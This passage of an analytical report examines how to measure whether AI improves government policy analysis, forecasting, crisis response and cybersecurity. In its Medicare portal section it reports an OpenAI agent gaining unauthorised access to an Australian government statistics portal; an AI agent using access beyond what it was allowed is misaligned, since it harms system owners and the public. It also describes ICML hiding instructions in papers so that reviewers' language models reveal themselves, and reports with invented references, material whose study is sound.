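ChatGPT appeared between the two periods, but the government also changed the rules between them, so the lower ratings for three of the four parts don't show that AI made the analysis worse. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025), the new framework brings the committee in earlier and concentrates its work on the rationale for a policy and the choice of options. Departments may have done less of the analysis by that stage, which could lower the ratings even if their work was as good as before.

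There are also too few assessments to detect a moderate improvement quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in first-time green ratings from 70% to 80%, an evaluator would need nearly 300 assessments from before the change and nearly 300 from after it. At the committee's recent pace, each set would take about seven years to accumulate.

Sweden had a sharper fall in the share of impact assessments judged acceptable, from around 60% in recent years to 41% in 2025, according to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026). The council also issued a record 252 opinions that year. Both changes could have happened because officials used AI to produce assessments faster but less carefully, or because the government was in a hurry, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

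The European Union's equivalent is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose nine members review the European Commission's impact assessments. The board charts its verdicts on first submissions by year, along with an average quality score, so an evaluator could use its records in the same way as Britain's. Its verdicts also have more force. According to Vaping Post's *أوروبا* (2026), the board can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations or a negative one. After a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit its assessment. After a second negative opinion, the proposal can go ahead only if the commissioners take a political decision to allow it.

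This makes it possible to see whether a judgement about analysis affects a decision. In November 2026, the board gave a negative opinion on the assessment for new tobacco rules, reportedly because of weak analysis of their proportionality, tax implications and social and economic consequences. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Commission Watchdog Rejects Tobacco Impact Assessment* (2026) says the proposals are now unlikely to appear before the end of the year. But commissioners can overrule the board, as they did in February 2022 when they proposed a law on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, which two negative opinions had delayed by about a year. British verdicts are only advisory. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) gave a red rating to the assessment for an immigration and asylum bill, but notes that the rating does not prevent the department from going ahead.

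These records also leave out proposals that never had an impact assessment. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission labelled several proposals "urgent" to skip parts of the usual process, including impact assessments. If departments increasingly skip assessments for their most rushed laws, the average quality of the remaining assessments will rise even if no official's analysis has improved.

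### A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems of a yearly series. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either a document task or a data task, and first did a shorter version of it without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

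In the document task, participants answered questions about long reports in which insurers describe their finances and risks. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing who had used AI. In the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset, and graders compared their answers with the correct ones.

| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
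| Documents | Quality (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Documents | Minutes taken | 50 | 33 | −34% |
| Data | Score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |
| Data | Minutes taken | 32.5 | 33.5 | Not significant |

On the document task, AI helped most with questions whose answers were in one section of the report. People with AI did worse than the control group on questions that required information from throughout the document. This matters because policy analysis often depends on combining scattered evidence. Staff who had scored in the lower half on the first task gained the most.

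Part of the quality gain may come from how the researchers worded the questions. One question was whether the firm's organisational structure was clearly documented, and 35% of the control group wrote little more than "yes" or "no". Under 5% of the AI group did so, because the tool usually gave more detail. These short answers scored 0 or 1 out of 4. If each lost two points for brevity, the control group's average on this question would fall by 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.32-point gap on the task as a whole. A second question had the same problem, with 25% of the control group giving short answers.

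The AI group scored higher when graders judged how full an answer was, and lower when they checked it against a known result. That pattern is worrying, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. Data professionals tended to choose the data task, and 49 of its 67 participants had perfect scores before they received any AI, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. About a quarter of the people in each task also dropped out, and participants timed themselves.

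GPT-4o is several generations old, and current models are much better at analysing data, so neither the 17% gain nor the 12% loss is a good estimate of what officials would achieve with AI today. The trial is more useful as a template for testing newer systems, provided that researchers tell participants how much detail to include.

### How better prose can raise the score

A much larger and more recent experiment involved academic reviewers instead of officials. In both jobs, a busy senior person has to judge a written analysis without redoing the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 17,886 reviewers assessed 24,661 papers. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the papers. Others had to work without them.

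The researchers started with 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the more permissive rule, and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. Reviews under the permissive rule were on average 250 characters longer, or about 7%. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rated them 0.08 higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Across all these papers, an extra 1,000 characters went with a rating about 0.20 higher, so 250 characters would account for about 0.05. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gap in ratings between the two rules fell to 0.04.

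This suggests that area chairs were partly rewarding length, but longer reviews may also contain more useful comments. A second test randomised reviewers instead of papers and found almost no difference in quality ratings (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.112 to 0.097). That interval includes 0.08, so the two tests are compatible. Both tests compare rules rather than actual AI use, and in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model.

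An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that length can mislead readers. Kim and colleagues cite a study at NeurIPS 2022, another machine learning conference, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. They also cite a trial at a third conference, in which automated feedback led 27% of the reviewers who received it to revise their reviews. The feedback made reviews longer, but blind evaluators also found them more informative. Graders therefore need a way to tell when extra length is useful.

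Policy panels also have difficulty telling good writing from good analysis. Under New Zealand's framework, they give credit for simple sentences, short paragraphs, helpful tables and correct grammar. Those are good qualities in a paper for a minister, but a chatbot can supply all of them in seconds without improving the analysis. Careful writing is therefore a weaker sign than it was before chatbots that the author took care over the evidence.

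Invented references are the clearest case of good presentation hiding bad work. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on a welfare compliance system. An academic had noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, and it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o but kept the recommendations. Earlier that year, a White House report on children's health also cited nonexistent studies.

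The Australian recommendations may have been sound, but if removing the invented sources did not change them, those sources had given them little support. Nobody can tell from such cases how common invented references are, because they are found only when somebody checks. A rise in cases could mean more invention or more checking.

### Making grades harder to inflate

The simplest precaution against padding is to set the same length limit for papers written with and without AI. The limit should leave room for the evidence, since a two-page cap could force writers to cut the analysis that AI had improved. If the papers already exist, the evaluator can compare those of similar length.

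Removing names does not make grading fully blind if readers can recognise AI prose, but an evaluator can measure the effect of the prose separately. Suppose the ministry's old papers score 3.2 on average. An AI system rewrites them without changing any fact or argument, and a blind panel gives the rewritten versions 3.5. If new papers written with AI score 3.6, better analysis can explain only 0.1 of the 0.4-point improvement. Someone has to check that the rewriting did not change the substance, which is tedious but possible on a small sample.

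Evaluators should check references in two stages. First, software can look up every reference to see whether it exists. Checking only a small sample is unreliable because if 5% of references are invented, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including none of them. Then a person has to read a sample of the real sources to see whether they support the claims. This is slower, but it catches references to real studies that found something else, which the lookup cannot.

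Planted flaws test whether anyone notices bad analysis. An evaluator could take an old paper on wheat purchases, multiply the storage savings by ten, and give it to officials with and without AI to review. The share who find the error is a score that polished writing cannot raise. The evaluator should also give the altered paper to the grading panel, which may do badly. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. A panel that misses most planted errors cannot show that errors have become rarer. (These papers should stay in exercises and never reach a minister.)

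The evaluator also has to know whether the graders are using AI. ICML banned some reviewers from using it and hid instructions in the papers they reviewed, telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who later admitted using AI. Some graders on a policy panel would probably break a ban too. The evaluator could check whether the panel's usual scores depend on AI by having it grade some of the papers together in a room without computers.

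### Checking predictions against trials

All these remedies still rely on somebody's opinion of a document, whereas a reader's taste cannot affect whether a prediction turns out to be right. Randomised trials also avoid the problem with scoring conditional forecasts, because they show what happens both with a policy and without it. The difference between the two outcomes is the policy's treatment effect.

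Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether AI models could predict the treatment effects in economics trials before seeing the results. Economists often publish a plan of what they will do and measure before they run a trial. Vivalt found 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026 and whose plans were detailed enough to turn into questions. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither model received the finished papers. One question was how much a set of changes to an online shop's terms would alter the percentage of visitors who bought something.

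This process produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the published paper. Vivalt then removed questions that did not match closely enough and results that could not be converted to a common scale, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The common scale is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much an outcome varies between people. If pupils' test scores have an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is five points.

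The main danger was leakage from the models' training data. Vivalt used several controls:

- Each model forecast only results that became public after its developer's stated cut-off date. For GPT-6 Astra, this meant papers from May 2026 onwards.
- Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had appeared.
- The models had no access to the web or other tools while forecasting.
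- The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers, but did so for some of the papers that Vivalt had excluded, so this check can work.
- Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half of the sample. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

These controls make leakage an unlikely explanation for the main result, though they depend on developers reporting their cut-off dates correctly.

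The median error of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts was 0.053 SD. Most treatment effects are also tiny, so comparing the forecasts with simple rules is more informative than the size of the error alone. One rule predicts that every trial will have the average effect of the other papers in the sample, and another predicts no effect.

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Average squared error |
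|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (862 questions, 21 papers) | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | – | 0.040 |
| Earlier trials of the same programme (different sample) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than that of the better simple rule. The last row comes from older development research. Its method, which predicts each trial's result by pooling other trials of the same programme and outcome, is closer to what a well-informed official might do. Vivalt warns that the samples differ, so the large gap in that row does not show how far Astra would beat this method on the same trials.

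For each answer, the models also gave a range meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so an official could use a range's width to tell which forecasts to doubt.

The 862 questions are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 21 papers, and a model that misunderstands one trial will probably get many of the questions about it wrong. The sample also favours trials with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. If researchers left disappointing outcomes out of their papers, forecasts of those outcomes were never scored.

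More capable models did not do much better. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, 0.023 for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and 0.021 for Astra. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, so a ministry might gain more from describing its policy fully than from waiting for the next model.

Vivalt's main results include no human forecasts of the same questions, and the method makes them hard to add. A model whose training data ends in April can still forecast a May result in October, but a person asked in October may already have read the paper or could look it up. A fair comparison would need experts' forecasts collected before the results came out. Vivalt and Stefano DellaVigna collected such forecasts for other trials in earlier work, and found that people's forecasts had predictive power but also systematic errors.

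This gap matters because Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, AI forecasts only need to beat human ones to be useful. Vivalt cites the Forecasting Research Institute as evidence that AI already forecasts geopolitical events better than people do, but the institute said only that the two were probably equal. Economists who know a programme well may or may not forecast its effects better than Astra.

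### From forecasting a trial to choosing a policy

A minister choosing between two programmes needs to know which is better, and small forecasting errors can reverse the order. After Vivalt removes the error due to chance variation in the trials, Astra's average squared error is 0.0145, or a typical error of about 0.12 SD. Suppose Astra predicts an effect of 0.10 SD for one programme and 0.06 SD for another. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the first programme is better only about 59% of the time. If the forecasts were 0.20 SD apart, that would rise to 88%. Forecasts for two versions of the same programme would probably err in the same direction, which would make the ranking more reliable, but Vivalt does not report how often the models rank competing options correctly.

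A minister also has to put a value on a programme's effects before comparing them with its costs. A 0.10 SD improvement in school attendance and a 0.10 SD improvement in farm income are the same size on Vivalt's scale, but a government may value them very differently, and one programme may cost ten times as much. Deciding how much each outcome is worth is a political judgement, and a more accurate forecast does not settle it.

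A policy may also work differently across a whole country than in a trial. A grant that helps 500 farmers store wheat will hardly change the market price. The same grant to every farmer could lower the price at harvest and raise it later in the year, or help nobody because there are not enough builders to build the silos. An AI system that predicted the trial's results perfectly could still be wrong about the national programme.

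An evaluator could test whether AI forecasts improve officials' choices by using trials that compare several versions of a programme. Before the results come out, a random half of the officials would see AI forecasts, and then all of them would say which version they would fund. Suppose three equally expensive versions of a crop insurance scheme turn out to raise enrolment by 2, 5 and 9 percentage points. If officials without forecasts choose each version equally often, their choices would raise enrolment by 5.3 points on average. If officials with forecasts choose the best version 60% of the time, the middle one 30% and the worst 10%, their average would be 7.1 points, an improvement of 1.8 points.

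The test would need dozens of trials, and it should include a group of experts who forecast the same effects without AI. It would cover only policies that someone can try on a few people first. A ministry cannot randomise whether the country's main wheat supplier restricts exports, so its advice on that question would still need a grading panel.

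## Timing the response to crises

In a crisis, a correct decision can come too late to help. Speed is easier to check than the quality of a policy paper because an evaluator can look up when each event happened. But an AI system may detect an outbreak five days sooner without anyone acting sooner, so the evaluator needs dates for the whole response, not just for detection.

### Dividing a response into steps

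A response has six steps: onset, detection, warning, decision, action and harm avoided. Onset is when the problem begins, and detection is when someone first recognises it. The warning step ends when the news reaches people with the power to act, so its date measures uptake. The decision and the action need separate dates because money or staff may arrive long after a minister has approved them. Harm avoided is an estimate of how much worse things would have been without the response, so it has no date.

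Suppose a country has a cholera outbreak, and compare its response with and without an AI surveillance system:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First patient falls ill | 1 May | 1 May |
| Someone recognises the outbreak | 9 May | 4 May |
| The warning reaches the health ministry | 10 May | 5 May |
| A committee releases emergency money | 14 May | 14 May |
| Clean water and treatment are in place | 20 May | 20 May |

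The AI system detects the outbreak five days earlier, but help arrives no sooner because the committee doesn't meet until 14 May. If an official could release the money between meetings, help might arrive on 15 May. With cases doubling every five days, there would be about half as many new cases a day when it arrived. That estimate of harm avoided depends on the doubling time, which the evaluator has to work out from the early cases.

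### The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks

Health agencies already have an indicator of this kind, the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under it, a country should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. The target measures performance, as Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* explains, while earlier frameworks such as the Global Health Security Index measure capacity. But 7-1-7 doesn't date the decision separately from the action, and it doesn't measure harm avoided.

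The emergence date needs a fixed definition. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from a Ugandan border post, gives one for each kind of event. For a disease that is always present, emergence is the day cases rose above the usual level by a preset amount. For other diseases, it is the day the first patient, or the first case linked to that patient, developed symptoms.

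Countries usually miss at least one part of the target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response) reports medians of 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for early response across Brazil, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Uganda and Vietnam. These medians are close to the target, but only a minority of events met all three parts. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 events in 2021 and 2022. AFENET, a network that trains epidemiologists in Africa, reports on 14 events in Tanzania. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* compares outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases with other outbreaks.

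| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Early response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |
| Tanzania | – | 86% | 79% | 43% |
| Vaccine-preventable outbreaks | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
| Other outbreaks | – | – | 60% | 40% |

For vaccine-preventable outbreaks, better detection alone might achieve little. If the three steps were independent, 0.73 × 0.78 × 0.39, or about 22%, of these outbreaks would meet the full target, close to the actual 23%. An AI system that detected every outbreak within a week would raise the share only to about 30%. Raising the response rate to the 60% achieved for other outbreaks would bring the share to about 34%, even if detection didn't improve. In Tanzania, however, AFENET identifies early detection as the main gap. An evaluator should therefore find the weakest step before predicting what an AI system will add.

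The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system searches news and other public information for signs of outbreaks. AI could plausibly speed up detection by reading more of this material, but the figures above don't separate outbreaks that AI helped to find from the rest, so they can't show that this system, or any other AI surveillance, changed the intervals.

To find out whether an AI warning system speeds up the response to outbreaks, an evaluator could record when the system first issued an alert, when an official opened it, and when a clinic or laboratory first reported the outbreak. An alert that came four days before the clinic's report offers a possible gain of four days. If the official opened it three days after it was sent, only one day is left. The evaluator could then compare districts that got the system early with those that got it later. Resolve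 to Save Lives' *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks between 2013 and 2025, so some countries have records from well before modern language models to use as a baseline.

The comparison would have to allow for the effect of 7-1-7. Uganda used the target to find delays in its earlier Ebola responses, including slow laboratory tests and cases that private clinics had missed. In 2025, according to Global Health Now (2026), Uganda detected an Ebola outbreak in 10 days and began to respond in one. If it had introduced an AI system in the same years, evaluators could easily have credited the system with this result. Detection still took longer than the seven-day target, and beginning a response is easier than completing the early actions.

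### Hurricane forecasts

Weather agencies have the best records for judging AI warnings because they can compare every forecast with what the weather did. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm every six hours and publishes its errors every year. In 2025 it began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind that learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared that model with the official forecasts for the same storms at the same times. These are the average distances, in nautical miles, between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre:

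| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the AI model's error was 16% smaller for forecasts two days ahead but slightly larger for those five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its biggest advantage was at four days, when its error was 27% smaller. The five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model wasn't yet available.

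The forecasters could see the AI model's output, but in the eastern Pacific they still did worse than the model alone when forecasting two or more days ahead. This usually happens when the AI performs better than people do on their own. But the forecasters were new to the model, and the National Weather Service describes 2025 as a season of experimentation.

The National Hurricane Center's official error records, on its *Forecast Verification* page, end with 2025. Unofficial figures for 2026 show a larger advantage for AI. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, analysed forecasts up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Franklin's figures stop before Hurricane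 Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, which struck Florida in October, so they provide little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

Future comparisons will be harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its staff consult. If the official forecast gets closer to the AI model's, AI may appear to have lost its advantage when forecasters have actually adopted the model.

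### From a better forecast to a better response

The Straits Times also reports that, in a DeepMind paper in *Nature*, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives forecasters about an extra day. But the National Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge are expected, and warnings about 36 hours before. A more accurate forecast doesn't lengthen either period unless the agency changes its practice, but it could reduce the area that has to prepare. The cone on the agency's maps, which shows where a storm's centre will probably go, is up to 8% narrower for 2026 because official forecasts have improved, though most of the five years of forecasts behind that change came before AI models.

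Accuracy can also conflict with usefulness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error overall, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a mayor can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Evaluators should therefore measure how much a forecast changes between updates as well as how large its error is.

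Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, provides good evidence that forecasters used an AI model's predictions, one link in the chain from forecast to response. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that, about three days before landfall, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. They predicted a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, while Melissa was still in Category 1, and named the model as a reason for their confidence. The official track was also accurate, with a forecast four days before landfall only 11 nautical miles off, according to the National Hurricane Center.

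KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that dozens of people still died. More might have died without the warnings, so the deaths don't show that the warnings failed, but the accurate forecast doesn't show that AI saved anyone either. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would need to know when people left exposed areas, when hospitals moved patients, and what both would have done if they had relied on the older models' forecasts. Shelter registers and hospital logs could show when people left and when patients were moved.

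In 2025 a government-led programme in India sent AI forecasts of when the monsoon would start to 38 million farmers. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), the forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's progress. Farmers who sow just before such a pause can lose their seed, so the pause was important to forecast.

Some of the messages came too late to use. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) divides the country into grid cells. In seven of them, the rains had begun before any forecast went out, by the definition of onset most relevant to farmers. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after onset. This happened partly because the programme kept sending messages until the weather service had declared the monsoon's arrival, and the service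 uses a different definition. The researchers excluded these late forecasts when they scored the model, which is fair because the model hadn't caused the delay, but anyone timing the whole response would have to include them.

The evidence that farmers act on forecasts comes from outside the 2025 programme. The University of Chicago cites an earlier study in about 250 villages and says that farmers change their decisions when they get accurate forecasts. Without a forecast, farmers often wait for the monsoon to arrive locally, even after hearing that it has reached the southern tip of India, and by then it may be too late to change crops or plant more land. In a 2024 pilot that reached 9.45 million farmers, 90% said the forecasts were useful for planting decisions, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. These findings make it likely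 that some of the 38 million changed their plans. But a farmer can find a forecast useful and still plant on the same day as they would have without it, so measuring the 2025 programme's effect on planting would require sowing dates from farmers who got the messages and from similar farmers who didn't.

### The Medicare portal

The same intervals apply when an AI system causes the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Documents that the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, allow an unusually complete timeline:

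| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
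| 24 September | The government announces it | 98 |

(The 84 days mix two time zones. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the gap is 83 days on Australian dates.)

Under the 7-1-7 standard, OpenAI took up to 55 days on a step that should take 7, and then at least 29 days on one that should take 1. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had reason to check, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, even though that period included a weekend and the email went unread for a day and a half. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August while it continued to investigate.

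The Australian government never detected the access on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In an evaluation of Australia's own surveillance, the detection interval therefore has no end date, and the 84 days measure the time until someone else told the government.

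The official response also included a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a request to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", but that is weak evidence of how good the response was, because the same 84 days could have been disastrous if the system had held patients' records.

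### Events that nobody detects

The Medicare access had no detection date until OpenAI searched its records. A list of breaches drawn up in July would have left it out, making the average detection time look better. Improved detection can also make the average look worse. Suppose a health agency finds ten outbreaks a year, each after five days, and misses five others. A new AI system finds those five, each after 40 days. The average detection time rises from 5 days to nearly 17, although the agency now knows about every outbreak.

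The share of all outbreaks found within seven days is a better measure. The total should include outbreaks discovered later. The agency found 10 out of 15 within seven days both before and after. The evaluator still has to look for missed events, for instance by testing stored blood samples or having outsiders search old clinic records. The evaluator can also plant realistic test cases, such as invented patient records, and count how many the system finds. The staff should know that tests will happen but not when.

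Better investigation can also move the recorded date of onset earlier, which makes detection look slower. If the first known patient fell ill on 10 March and the clinic raised the alarm on 16 March, detection took six days. If an AI search of hospital records then finds a linked patient who fell ill on 3 March, detection took 13 days and missed the seven-day target. The evaluator should use the same method to date onset in every year, ideally with people who don't know which outbreaks had AI assistance. Countries have a reason to choose the later of two possible onset dates, because money may now depend on the result. The Pandemic Fund, which pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries, has included 7-1-7 in its results framework, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

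### Easier crises

A response can look faster because the year's crises were easier. The National Hurricane Center's equivalent of a naive forecast is a simple statistical model based only on how past storms behaved and what the current one is doing. The centre uses it to calculate skill:

Skill = 100 × (simple model's error − forecast error) / simple model's error

In the eastern Pacific, the average official track error at 48 hours fell from 53.2 nautical miles in 2020–2024 to 42.4 in 2025. The simple model's error also fell, from 160.9 to 143.5. If skill relative to the simple model had stayed the same, the official error would have fallen to about 47.5, so easier storms account for roughly half of the improvement.

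Atlantic wind-speed forecasts had the opposite problem in 2025. The official error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, up from an average of 10.0 over the previous five years, and the centre missed its goal of 10 knots. But rapid strengthening was unusually common that year, and the simple model's error rose by 40%, so skill went up slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Anyone who looked only at the raw error would have concluded that AI models had made the forecasts worse in their first season.

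There is no standard model of how difficult an outbreak is to handle, but an evaluator can at least compare responses to similar diseases. In the 7-1-7 Alliance's data, 23% of vaccine-preventable outbreaks and 40% of others met the full target. At those rates, if the vaccine-preventable share of a country's outbreaks fell from 60% to 30%, the share of all its outbreaks meeting the target would rise from 30% to 35% without any improvement in its response to either kind.

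### Speed bought with false alarms

An AI system can detect events sooner by raising the alarm on weaker evidence. Suppose it screens 10,000 signals, such as news reports and clinic records, of which 10 point to real outbreaks. It flags 95% of the real outbreaks (its sensitivity) and ignores 98% of the harmless signals (its specificity).

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

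Only about one alarm in 22 is real, because harmless signals are so common that even a 2% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If investigators can check 20 alarms a day and the faster system's alarms all arrive together, they will need more than ten days to check them all, and a real outbreak will wait about five days on average. An older system with a specificity of 99.8% takes three days longer to raise an alarm but produces only about 20 false alarms. Investigators can check all its alarms in a day and a half, so a real outbreak waits less than a day on average. Including the three-day delay, they confirm it after nearly four days, which is still sooner than with the faster system.

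A second automatic check could make the early alarms usable. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, about nine true alarms and four false ones would remain. If the two checks tended to make the same errors, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

The National Hurricane Center evaluates forecasts of rapidly strengthening storms with the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The AI system above would score 9.5 / (9.5 + 0.5 + 200), or about 5%, and the older one about 32%. But the index gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Missing the start of a pandemic could be far worse than checking 200 false alarms, so a health agency might reasonably choose the system with the lower score, provided it hired enough people to check the alarms.

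### Time to exploit and time to patch

Cybersecurity allows a direct test of how competent defenders are relative to attackers, because evaluators can date the actions of both. For each software flaw, they record when it became public, when someone first used it in an attack, when the maker released a patch, and when organisations installed the patch. The last date matters most to defenders, because a patch protects an organisation only once it is installed.

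The evaluator should compare the dates flaw by flaw. These invented figures show why, counting in days from when each flaw became public:

| Flaw | First attack | Patch installed | Days exposed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 0 |

Attackers exploited three of the five flaws (A to E) before defenders had patched them, even though the median time to install a patch, 8 days, was shorter than the median time to attack, 10 days. If AI helps defenders patch D and E in one day instead of five, the average patching time will fall but exposure will stay the same, because both were already patched before any attack. Patching A on the first day would remove seven days of exposure.

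An evaluator could judge 2026 by following every flaw that became public that year for 90 days and comparing the results with those from an earlier year. The equal period prevents older flaws from looking more dangerous only because attackers have had longer to use them. Flaws with no known attack should stay in the data as "not attacked within 90 days". Some of them will have been attacked without anyone noticing, but leaving them out would make attackers look faster than they are.

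The Medicare portal was attacked 84 days before Services Australia learned of the flaw on 10 September, so the time to exploit was minus 84 days. Security staff had begun to fix the system by 14 September. Even if they had finished on the day the email arrived, they would have shortened the exposure by only a few days out of nearly ninety. Yet the agency would have scored fairly well on patching speed alone. One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gained an advantage in 2026, but if enough others were like it, finding flaws before attackers do would matter more than patching them quickly.

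## Measuring success in international coordination

International coordination is harder to measure than forecasting, policy analysis or crisis response because there are few cases. A weather agency can score many forecasts in a season, but governments conclude only a few major global treaties in a decade. A treaty usually comes years after the first warning, and it takes more years to tell whether it worked. If nearly every country joins, few non-members are left to compare with the members. Agreements also have many causes, such as an election, a recession or a frightening accident. If negotiators use AI and their treaty succeeds, the success is therefore only weak evidence that AI helped.

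### Stages of coordination and their baselines

An evaluator can get results sooner by timing each stage of an agreement. Governments recognise a problem, agree on a text and ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding. Someone then checks whether they comply. Finally, the evaluator asks whether they behave differently from how they would have behaved without the agreement. Four agreements give rough baselines for the early stages:

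| Agreement | Problem recognised | Text agreed | In force or in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | October 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| High seas treaty on marine life outside national waters | November 2004 | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | January 2020 | May 2025 | Not yet |

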